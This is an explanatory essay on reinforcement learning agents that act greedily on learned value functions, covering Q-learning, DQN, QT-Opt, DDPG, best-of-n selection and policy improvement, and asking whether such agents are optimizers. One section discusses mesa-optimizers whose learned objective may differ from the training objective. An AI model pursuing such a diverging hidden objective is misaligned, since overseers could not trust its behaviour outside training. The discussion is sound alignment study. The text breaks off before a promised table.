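# Greedy action selection over learned value functions as a minimal form of optimization

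## Value functions, greedy policies and the definition of an optimizer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can in an environment such as a video game, a robot's surroundings or a toy maze. Many agents use a learned function to score every available action, then take the action with the highest score. This rule is a minimal form of maximization, and it is unclear whether an agent that follows it is an optimizer in any interesting sense or, if it is, what its objective would be.

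### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent receives a *state*, a description of its situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a number, the *reward*, and the next state. A *policy* is any rule that assigns actions to states. The standard theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A problem that satisfies this assumption is called a *Markov decision process*.

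The quantity to maximize is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps late counts for about 35% of its face value.

A value function predicts return. The *state-value function* V gives the expected return from a state under a stated policy. The *action-value function* Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy, much as a winning chess position is worth little to a player who will throw it away. In a finite problem at least one policy does best from every state, and the value functions of that optimal policy carry an asterisk. They satisfy a consistency condition, the *Bellman optimality equation*:

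$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over the possible outcomes, since the environment may be random. The optimal value functions satisfy this equation, and Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that they are its only solutions. A condition on a single step therefore determines the discounted sum of rewards over the whole future.

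This is what makes the short rule workable. The *greedy policy* takes, in every state, the action with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

An agent with exact optimal values loses nothing by acting greedily, even though "greedy" in computer science usually describes a procedure that picks the option that looks best now and ignores later consequences. The values already include those consequences. The agent can choose greedily from Q alone because Q gives the value of each action. If it had only V, it would also need to know which state each action leads to, so that it could look one step ahead and compare the results.

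### A corridor of seven cells

As an example, suppose an agent is in a corridor of cells numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. It can move left, stay or move right. Entering cell 7 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Every other step gives a reward of 0, and moving left in cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. In this example, γ is 0.9.

A single step from cell 6 earns the reward, so the optimal value of cell 6 is 1. The reward comes one step later from cell 5, so the value there is 0.9, and each cell further left reduces the value by another factor of 0.9. Staying put delays the reward by one step and moving left delays it by two, except in cell 1, where the wall makes the two actions equivalent.

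| Cell | Optimal value V* | Q* of left | Q* of stay | Q* of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.590 |

A greedy agent in cell 3 compares 0.590, 0.656 and 0.729 and moves right. It compares three more numbers in cell 4, moves right again, and reaches cell 7 after four moves. It would also go straight to cell 7 from cell 1. It never computes a route, and nothing in its decisions refers to cell 7. The margin in favour of moving right is always a tenth of the current cell's value, so it shrinks from 0.1 in cell 6 to 0.059 in cell 1.

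The agent's preference for reaching the goal sooner comes from the discount factor γ, which its designer chooses. Murphy shows this with a similar, shorter grid. If γ is 0, only the step into the goal has any value, so the values don't help an agent further away choose an action. If γ is 1, every action in the corridor is worth 1 in every cell, because the agent can always fetch the reward later. A greedy agent with perfectly correct values could then stand still forever, depending on how it breaks ties.

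### Q-learning and DQN

Anyone who knows the layout of the corridor can fill in the table by hand. An agent usually lacks that knowledge and has to estimate Q from experience. *Q-learning*, the classic method, starts from arbitrary values and corrects one of them after each step. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and landed in s′. Then

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

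where α is a learning rate. The bracket holds the gap between a *target*, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the current estimate. Part of the target is itself an estimate, which the agent trusts for the time being. When s′ ends the episode, the target is simply r.

In the corridor, let all values start at 0 and let α be 1. The first time the agent happens to walk straight from cell 1 to cell 7, only the value of moving right from cell 6 changes, from 0 to 1. A second such walk gives moving right from cell 5 a value of 0.9. After six such walks, all the values for moving right are correct. The values for staying and moving left remain at 0 until the agent tries those actions, which is one reason training includes random moves. These usually come from *ε-greedy* exploration, which takes a random action with some small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. As Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning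 to Play*, the update uses the value of the best next action whatever the agent does next, so the values describe greedy behaviour even while the agent is exploring. With a table of values, the method provably converges to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls suitably.

A table is impractical for a video game, where almost every screen is new. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaces the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. In a single pass, it predicts the return that would follow from each valid action (games have between 4 and 18).

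During training, the program stores the most recent million frames and draws random batches of 32 transitions from them. It computes the Q-learning target for each transition and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between prediction and target. Murphy describes a refinement from the 2015 version of DQN, which computes the targets with a frozen copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. Without the frozen copy, every change to the network's weights would also change the targets. Even with this refinement, the convergence guarantee for tables does not carry over to networks in general, and Q-learning with a network can diverge. Mnih and colleagues also set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so the network learned to predict something other than the game score.

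After training, an agent estimates the value of each action from the screen and takes the action with the highest estimate. The agents that Mnih and colleagues tested were not purely greedy, since they still chose 5% of their actions at random. They outperformed all previous approaches on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three, but on the submarine game Seaquest they averaged 1,705 points against the human's 28,010.

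*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports a larger trial of DQN on 49 games. With the same network design and settings for every game, DQN did better than earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them and performed at over 75% of the level of a professional human player on more than half. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could get behind it and knock out bricks from the back. Kumaran and Hassabis call such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted". The acting rule uses only the current screen, so any foresight must come from the learned values.

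### Actors and planners

DQN is a *model-free* agent, meaning that it acts without using a model to predict the results of its actions. Not all model-free agents are greedy. An *actor-critic* agent is often model-free too, but it learns two functions, a critic that estimates V or Q and an actor that outputs actions directly. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training. After training, the actor can run alone, without comparing any scores.

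The difference between the two designs is sometimes small. A program can easily find the best of eighteen buttons, but it can't check every possible torque on a robot's joints because the torques are continuous. Murphy describes DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which avoids this problem by training an actor to predict the action to which the critic assigns the highest value. The actor chooses roughly the same action as the greedy agent, but without the maximization.

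A *planner*, in the other direction, has a model of the environment, such as the rules of a game, and simulates several steps ahead before it acts. Traditional chess programs pair a search function, which explores possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions at the end of them. In an overview of game-playing methods, Plaat classifies each method by how it selects positions to examine, how it backs up their scores to the present position, and how it evaluates them. Classical alpha-beta search goes through the moves from left to right and backs up scores by minimax, which assumes that each side makes its best reply. Monte Carlo tree search, a newer method that samples continuations, selects positions adaptively and averages their scores. For DQN, Plaat leaves the selection and backup entries blank and lists only an evaluation. This is a fair description of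 the agent when it chooses an action, but during training values do pass backwards from state to state, one step per update, as the six walks along the corridor show.

### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential definition of an optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function". The objective function must be "explicitly represented within the system". Learning algorithms qualify because they search through settings of a network's weights, and planning algorithms because they search through plans.

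Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects on the world. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The person who designed it was the optimizer, because they searched through possible designs and chose this one. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues argue that training optimizes image-classifying neural networks to make few errors, but that these networks generally do not optimize anything themselves.

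They drew the line there because they worried that training might produce a network that runs its own optimization process, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*, and that its objective might differ from the one that guided the training. An agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may have acquired the objective of reaching doors or that of reaching red things, and the difference would show only in a maze with blue doors. The *mesa-objective* is the objective that the system actually uses in its search. The *behavioural objective* is the one that an observer would infer from the system's behaviour, and even a bottle cap has one in the trivial sense that it behaves like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search tends to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

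The greedy agent is a borderline case. It scores every available action and takes the best, and the definition allows a search over outputs. But there may be only three actions, as in the corridor, and DQN computes all the scores in one pass of the network, so the process hardly resembles a search. A typical image classifier also ends by picking the highest of a row of scores, and Hubinger and colleagues do not count classifiers as optimizers. One can reply that Q is closer to an objective than a classifier's scores are, because it ranks actions by their predicted consequences, whereas the classifier's scores rate how well a label fits. But the definition also requires the objective function to be explicitly represented, and the trained agent contains Q, which is a prediction of return, rather than the reward function. It is debatable whether a prediction can serve as the objective function.

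A Q-network could also perform search internally. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into the calculation of Q, and they suggest that a DQN agent with a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar algorithm on its own. Such an agent would be an optimizer even if its final greedy choice of action did not count as optimization. The corridor requires no internal search, since a table of eighteen numbers is enough to walk it. Whether plain DQN meets the definition is disputed, and the answer depends largely on how much search is involved in taking the maximum of a short list.

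## The maximization step: what is searched and how thoroughly

### Taking the maximum as an algorithm

The greedy step can be programmed as a short loop. Given the state and a list of available actions, the loop computes Q for the first action and stores that action with its score. It then scores each remaining action in turn and replaces the stored action and score whenever the new score is higher. The agent takes the action stored at the end. For n actions, this requires n evaluations of Q and n − 1 comparisons.

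The loop scores every action, so it always finds the highest-scoring one, and in this narrow sense it is an exhaustive search. But it lacks most of what programmers associate with search. It is model-free, so it doesn't simulate consequences, and it doesn't revise candidates. A route planner can change one leg of a passable route and test the result, whereas the greedy step scores each action once and stops. It also keeps nothing from one decision to the next, so when the agent in the corridor reaches cell 4, the three numbers it compared in cell 3 are gone.

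### Bits per step and bits per journey

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a way to quantify this kind of selection in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a baseline, meaning a probability for each outcome when nothing is optimizing. Take the outcome that actually occurred, add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good, and convert the result to bits:

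$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{outcome at least as good})}$$

In an example from *How to measure optimisation power*, a result that one random try in a million would match counts as 19.9 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky extends the idea from outcomes to single actions and plans when their expected utility is known.

For the greedy step, Q ranks the actions, and the baseline is a random choice among n equally likely actions. The baseline picks the best action with probability 1/n, so picking it counts as log₂ n bits. This is 1.6 bits for the three moves in the corridor and about 4.2 bits for the 18 actions of an Atari game. These figures are maximums. If two actions tie for first place, the step counts as one bit less, and if all the actions tie, it counts as zero. A near-tie still counts in full because the measure depends only on the order of the scores, not on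 how far apart they are.

The choice of baseline matters a good deal. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that nobody has said what a "random try" is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this assumption explicit with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Random button presses are a reasonable default for an Atari agent, but random text is a poor default for a language model because the model's unassisted output is already far better.

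Four bits is very little, but the bits accumulate over a sequence of decisions. A greedy agent in cell 1 of the corridor reaches cell 7 in six moves, and only one of the 3⁶ = 729 possible six-move sequences does so. Selecting that sequence amounts to 9.5 bits, six times the figure for a single step. The agent computes 18 scores along the way, three for each move, while a program that compared whole routes would have to consider 729. A thousand decisions among 18 buttons could in principle amount to more than 4,000 bits.

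So a small number of bits per step puts no fixed limit on what a long sequence can achieve, because the limit rises with every step. The total can fall well short of that limit, because many sequences may lead to equally good outcomes. With seven moves instead of six, 10 of the 2,187 possible sequences reach cell 7, so arriving in time counts for only 7.8 bits. With no deadline, a random walker eventually gets there, so arrival alone counts for zero bits. Whether the separate choices add up to a hard-to-reach outcome depends on whether the scores consistently favor moves in the same direction, which the loop does not ensure.

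### When the actions cannot be listed

Looping over the actions requires a finite list of them, which many tasks don't provide. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, give the example of an arm with seven joints. Three settings per joint (backward, off, forward) produce 3⁷ = 2,187 combined actions, and ten settings produce ten million. If the torques are continuous, finding the best action means running an iterative optimization at every time step, which Lillicrap and colleagues considered too slow for large networks.

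Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, ran one anyway. Their robot arms picked objects out of a bin using a camera image, and each action specified a movement and rotation of the gripper, whether to open or close it, and whether to end the attempt. To choose an action, the program uses the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw 64 random actions and score each one with Q.
2. Keep the best six and fit a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) to them.
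3. Draw 64 new actions from that distribution and score those.

Each decision therefore involves 128 scores, and the later candidates depend on the scores of the earlier ones, whereas a plain argmax doesn't revise its candidates. Kalashnikov and colleagues wanted a method that could handle several peaks, because Q may be high for a movement towards either of two objects and low for a movement towards the gap between them. The search still covers only the next movement, and the program doesn't simulate what the objects will do.

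The robots succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects they had not encountered in training, with up to 20 time steps per attempt. One knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. Others followed a ball that had rolled out of the gripper, which is easy for an agent that chooses a new action at every step instead of following a fixed plan.

An earlier grasping system also chose actions greedily, but its score predicted only whether the next grasp would succeed. When Kalashnikov and colleagues trained both systems on their own stored grasps, the earlier one succeeded 67% of the time and QT-Opt 87%. The earlier system also couldn't control the opening and closing of the gripper, so the gap has more than one cause. Still, the result fits the view that the preparatory moves come from what the score predicts, not from how thoroughly the program searches for the maximum.

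DDPG, the actor-critic method of Lillicrap and colleagues, moves the maximization into training. The program feeds a batch of stored states to the actor, μ, and calculates how the critic's score would change if each proposed action moved slightly. It then adjusts the actor's weights θ so that its actions move in the direction of higher scores:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)} \; \nabla_\theta\, \mu(s) \,\right]$$

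where J is the expected return. The first factor is the slope of Q with respect to the action and the second converts a change in the action into a change in the weights. This is gradient ascent on Q, spread over millions of training examples. The method solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks, and on some of them a few training runs produced better policies than a planner with full access to the simulator's equations.

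### Scoring N sampled candidates

Another approach is to draw N actions from a model that proposes plausible ones, score them, and take the best. A larger N makes the maximization stronger. In the corridor, suppose the agent draws N moves at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the one with the highest Q*. It moves right whenever at least one draw is "right", which has probability 1 − (2/3)ᴺ.

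| N | Chance of moving right in one step | Chance of walking straight from cell 1 to cell 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 70% | 12% |
| 5 | 87% | 43% |
| 10 | 98% | 90% |

Small differences in the strength of one step become large ones over six.

This design became common in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions without trying new actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced BCQ, which trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. At each step, BCQ draws ten actions from this model, uses a second network to adjust each by at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest Q. It imitates the data if it draws one sample and makes no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if samples and adjustment are unlimited. In tests on recordings of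 an expert, performance dropped clearly as Φ increased, because the agent began to choose actions whose values it had overestimated.

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the adjustment, which leaves N as the only dial. They also put N into the training target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i=1,\dots,N} Q(s',a'_i)\right], \qquad a'_i \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s')$$

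Here μ is the model that imitates the recorded behaviour. With N = 1, the equation gives the value of imitating that behaviour, and as N grows it approaches Q-learning restricted to actions that μ might propose. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that with exact tables a larger N never gives a worse policy. They also show that the values fall short of the optimum by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest expected shortfall in any single choice. That factor is 99 when γ is 0.99.

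A small N often sufficed. In one test with a simulated running robot, the recorded actions were random and earned a return of about 0. Sampling five random actions per step and taking the one with the highest learned Q-value raised the return to 2,000. As N increased from 5 to 400, performance rose steadily on some datasets, as the theory predicts, but tended to fall on datasets that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute the fall to inaccurate learned values. In another set of tasks, the best N ranged from 8 to 128.

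Maximizing by sampling also takes a lot of computation. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, worked with simulated robot arms whose policy produces an action by gradually refining random noise. Their method pushes the action in the direction of increasing Q at each stage of the refinement, so it performs gradient ascent when choosing an action, whereas DDPG does so during training. Taking the best of 4 unguided samples gave worse results than this guidance and needed far more computation. Taking the best of 16 did about as well as guidance or slightly better, and 4 guided samples matched 16 unguided ones. The number of candidates is therefore only a rough guide to how strongly a procedure maximizes, since following a gradient can replace many samples.

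### Best-of-n selection with language models

The same procedure is often used with language models, usually under the name *best-of-n*. The program draws n responses from a base model, scores them with a learned reward function, and returns the highest-scoring one. No later step follows a single response, so the reward alone can serve as the value.

A standard way to describe the strength of the selection is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. This is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them. Its usual formula follows from a short calculation. Rank each response by its percentile u among everything the base model might produce, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The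 divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For n = 3 it is 0.43 nats (0.62 bits), for n = 10 it is 1.40 nats (2.0 bits), and for n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats (8.5 bits). An agent that picks the top action from a fixed list of n diverges from random choice by the full log n, since it returns the same action every time. Best-of-n remains partly random, and the second term accounts for that.

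*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, a divergence of one bit (about 0.69 nats), but the formula keeps growing with the number of samples n. The derivation above assumes that no two draws coincide. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts, which rarely repeat word for word, but can be far too high for an agent that has only three sensible buttons to click.

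Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected response beats a fresh draw from the base model with a probability of at most n/(n + 1). That limit is 75% with 3 samples and 91% with 10, so more samples can add little on this measure. The limit on divergence is part of the method's appeal. *Value Flows* (2025), an offline reinforcement learning paper, picks the best of N sampled actions partly because this implicitly keeps the agent close to the behaviour it imitates.

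An agent that browses the web or controls a computer makes many such choices in a row, so its critic has to predict how the rest of the task will go. Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026), in *Best-of-Q*, built an agent of this kind that closely resembles DQN. At each step, a vision-language model, which reads screenshots as well as text, proposes three actions. A small network trained on past attempts predicts the return of each, and the agent executes the action with the highest predicted return. On 590 web tasks, this raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 38.8% to 55.7%, and that of the much stronger GPT-4.1 from 82.4% to 88.8%.

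Biré and colleagues also tested an agent that chose among the three proposals at random. With GPT-4.1 it succeeded on only 72.1% of tasks, so the gain came from ranking the proposals, not from generating more of them. A choice among three provides at most 1.6 bits, but the small model needed about ten steps for each task it completed, and the choices add up as they do in the corridor. Maximization is still limited by the proposals, because it can only select an action that is on the list. When Biré and colleagues examined in detail a flight-booking task that the smaller model kept failing, they found that its main problem was the quality of the proposals.

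Other systems differ in how they generate or score candidates. The agent in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) draws ten candidate search queries or answers per step. Its critic learned from pairs of actions which one was preferable, so its scores are not strictly predictions of return. The robot in *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) samples short sequences of movements and executes the one with the highest Q. Its designers make the sampling more random because near-identical candidates would offer little choice. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf language model to pick among the candidates, without learning an action-value function.

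More candidates do not reliably help here either. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that adding the same amount of sampling at every step had inconsistent effects and used computation inefficiently. It proposes adding samples only at steps where the sampled actions disagree.

### Search as a matter of degree

Agents may score anything from one action to several hundred, so a sharp line between searching and not searching looks arbitrary. The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers. It later adopts the narrower term "selection" for this. Its main example of something that doesn't search is a thermostat, which considers no candidates.

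| Agent | Actions scored per decision | Source of the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, after training | 0 | The actor outputs one action directly |
| Best-of-Q | 3 | Proposals from a vision-language model |
| BCQ | 10 | Imitation model, with small adjustments |
| DQN | 4 to 18 | Fixed list |
| QT-Opt | 128 | Random draws, then draws near the best six |
| EMaQ | 5 to 400 | Imitation model |

On this view the greedy agent does search, but very little, whereas programs that explore a game tree may examine tens of thousands of positions before a move. The number of options examined is an imperfect measure of search, though. GPT-4.1 filters out nearly every useless click before making its three proposals, so they may be worth more than 128 random ones. The essay's author similarly accepts in the comments that a program taking five steps of gradient descent in a space of a billion parameters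 is not very search-like, because most of the optimization went into producing its starting point.

In the same discussion, the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the count altogether. He describes a search process as one that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that scores well on it. Listing actions and evaluating them is one way to do that, but he calls it "wildly inefficient". Better methods may evaluate hardly any candidates.

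Wentworth's criterion divides the agents differently. Taken alone, the argmax loop and the cross-entropy method are general in his sense, because they will maximize any Q-function they are given. A DQN agent's behaviour changes at the next step if its Q-function is replaced, whereas a trained DDPG agent with a new critic behaves as before until someone retrains the actor. But neither agent as a whole accepts a new objective directly. Sending the corridor agent to cell 1 instead of cell 7 would require 18 new values, and computing them is most of the problem.

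## Where the optimization takes place: in training, in the greedy step or inside the network

A greedy agent does most of its optimization in training, before it acts. Training produces the values and the greedy step only compares them, so computing 18 new values is most of the problem. If a large network computes the values, some optimization may also happen inside the network as it does so.

### Direct and amortized optimization

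*Direct optimization* begins when a problem arrives and computes a solution to that particular problem. A chess program that explores thousands of continuations before each move works this way. *Amortized optimization* does the work in advance. It fits a function to many problems and their solutions, and a new problem then costs only one evaluation of that function. The term comes from accounting, since all the later uses share the cost of training. In symbols:

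$$\text{direct:}\quad x^*(s) = \arg\max_x U(s,x) \qquad\quad \text{amortized:}\quad \varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\,\text{loss}\big(f_\varphi(s),\, x^*(s)\big)\right]$$

Here U(s, x) is the score of solution x to problem s, and f is a function with adjustable parameters φ, such as a neural network. Direct optimization repeats the maximization for every problem s. Amortized optimization adjusts φ over a collection D of training problems and then keeps only the fitted function.

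QT-Opt optimizes directly by searching over actions at every step, whereas DDPG amortizes the search by training an actor to output roughly what it would return. With language models, best-of-n selection is direct optimization, and fine-tuning the model on past winners amortizes it.

A greedy agent combines amortized and direct optimization. Its values are amortized because training has condensed a great deal of experience into Q. Q-learning has no correct values to copy, so it trains on estimated targets instead. When the agent acts, it does a small amount of direct optimization by comparing the values of the available actions. A trained actor doesn't make this comparison, while a chess engine that searches with a learned evaluation does much more direct optimization.

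The distinction matters most in situations unlike those in training. Suppose someone digs a pit in cell 5 of the corridor after the agent has learned its values. A planner stops in cell 4 as soon as its model includes the pit. An agent with a table walks into the pit, because its value for moving right from cell 4 is still 0.81. A network that takes a picture of the corridor as input might give the move a high or a low score, depending on the pictures it was trained on. An amortized agent's behaviour in a new situation depends on how its function approximator generalizes. The greedy step can't correct a wrong score, because it only ranks the scores it receives.

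A planner with enough computation can also depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, which is a reason to expect amortized agents to be more predictable. That reason is weaker if developers spend the extra computation on generating more experience, because an amortized agent can learn an extreme strategy it comes across while exploring, just as a planner can find one.

### When the greedy step improves on a policy

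How much the greedy step adds depends on whose behaviour Q evaluates. Suppose Qᵖ gives the exact expected return of taking an action and then following some policy p, and let p′ be the greedy policy for Qᵖ. According to the *policy improvement theorem*, p′ does at least as well as p from every state. The proof is short:

$$\begin{aligned} V^{p}(s) \;&\le\; \max_a Q^{p}(s,a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{p'}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma V^{p}(s_1) \,\right] \\ &\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p'}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 V^{p}(s_2) \,\right] \\ &\le\; \dots \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p'}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \right] \;=\; V^{p'}(s) \end{aligned}$$

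The first inequality holds because Vᵖ(s) is an average of Qᵖ(s, a) over the actions p might take, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. The expression at the end of the first line is the return from one greedy action followed by p. Applying the same inequality in the next state makes the second action greedy too, and so on. The leftover term goes to zero if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

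As an example, let p be a policy that moves left, stays or moves right in the corridor with equal probability.

| Cell | Value of moving at random | Value of acting greedily on the random policy's Q |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.629 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.358 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.590 |

The random walker's values are low, but they rise towards cell 7, so an agent that acts greedily on them moves right everywhere. A single greedy step turns a random walk into the optimal policy and multiplies the value of cell 1 by ten.

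If the greedy step doesn't improve on policy p in any state, then Vᵖ(s) equals the maximum of Qᵖ(s, a) over actions in every state. This is the Bellman optimality equation, so p is already optimal. Conversely, acting greedily on Q* gives an optimal policy, and evaluating that policy gives Q* again. The greedy step is still needed to choose an action, but it can't produce a better policy than the one the values already describe. Q-learning aims to learn Q* directly, since its targets contain the maximum. If a critic has instead learned to evaluate a suboptimal policy, the greedy step can still improve on that policy.

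One greedy step does not always reach the optimum. An agent that always stays put has a value of 0 in every cell, and its only action with a positive score is moving right from cell 6. If ties go to staying, the greedy step changes the policy only in that cell. Evaluating the new policy and acting greedily again corrects cell 5, and the whole corridor takes six rounds. Alternating evaluation and greedy improvement in this way is called *policy iteration*. With exact values, it eventually reaches the optimum because every round improves the policy and the corridor has only 3⁶ = 729 deterministic policies.

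### One greedy step against planning over many states

Correcting one cell per round is slow because each greedy choice looks only one action ahead. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) study the best possible update when the agent can change its policy only in a set S of states. They prove that finding this update is equivalent to solving a smaller decision problem on S, with the agent following its old policy everywhere else.

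An agent often knows little about what happens outside S, so the paper also considers a simpler problem that ends when the agent leaves S, with the old policy's value from that point as the final reward. The solution to this problem is worth at least as much as taking one greedy action and then following the old policy, and at most as much as the best possible update. If an agent that leaves S can never return, the solution is worth as much as the best update.

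Suppose the old policy in the corridor is to stay put, and S is cells 4, 5 and 6. Planning over all three cells finds the route to cell 7 and gives cell 4 a value of 0.81, but taking one greedy action from cell 4 and then staying put is worth 0.

Planning in this sense doesn't require an explicit model. Oren and colleagues point out that training repeatedly on stored transitions also approximately solves such a problem, with the stored data serving as an implicit model. DQN trains on a memory of a million frames, so on this view it does a lot of planning during training and very little when it acts.

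### When the highest estimate is the wrong choice

The policy improvement theorem assumes exact values. Oren and colleagues show that when the values are exact, choosing the action with the highest value is the best rule for a single state. With estimated values, the best rule depends on how uncertain each estimate is.

They treat the error in each action value as random noise that averages to zero, with a different variance for each action. They also assume that the new policy should stay fairly close to the old one. After some approximations, this leads to the rule

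$$p_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; p(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left( \frac{1}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2(s,a)} \cdot \hat{A}(s,a) \right)$$

The estimated *advantage* Â is the amount by which an action's value exceeds the average under the old policy. The variance of the error in that estimate is σ². The constant τ² describes how widely true advantages vary, and β sets how close the new policy stays to the old one. The fraction in the middle shrinks uncertain estimates towards zero.

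Suppose τ² is 1. Action A has an estimated advantage of 0.5 with error variance 3, and action B has 0.3 with error variance 0.25. Plain argmax selects A. The rule shrinks A's advantage to 0.125 and B's to 0.24, so it favours B. It still selects B as β approaches zero, when it becomes a maximum over the shrunken estimates, so the preference for B is not just caution about changing the policy. The rule reduces to ordinary argmax when the errors vanish as well.

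Oren and colleagues tested the rule in 20 grid environments, adding the assumed kind of noise to exact values. It beat plain argmax and every other rule they tried. They also added it to a version of AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with tree search, and tested it on 9×9 Go. This raised playing strength by an average of 108 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. When both versions also used a learned Q, the gap grew to 277 points. The original version played worse with the learned Q because it couldn't discount each action's score separately.

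The word "optimal" in the paper's title has a narrow meaning. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that different assumptions about errors or goals would produce a different rule. Their derivation also requires a variance for each action, which an ordinary Q-network doesn't provide.

### One-step lookahead as a Newton step

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) gives a more favourable theoretical account of choosing greedily from imperfect values. An agent with an estimate of V and a model of the environment looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value. Bertsekas shows that this amounts to one step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation.

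Newton's method solves a curved equation by replacing the curve with its tangent at the current guess, solving the resulting linear equation and using the solution as the next guess. The Bellman equation is curved because it contains a maximum over actions. Fixing the actions with a policy removes the maximum and makes the equation linear. The full equation is the upper envelope of these linear equations, and the greedy policy for the current estimate selects the one that touches the envelope at that estimate, which is the tangent. Solving this linear equation gives the true value of the greedy policy. An agent that acts greedily therefore achieves the value that a Newton step would compute, without computing it.

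Close to the solution, a Newton step roughly squares the error. Bertsekas illustrates this with a control problem in which the state is a number x and the agent chooses a number u to minimize total cost. With all constants set to 1, the next state is x + u, each step costs x² + u², and the lowest possible total cost is 1.618x². The table shows the result of looking one step ahead with an estimated cost of Kx².

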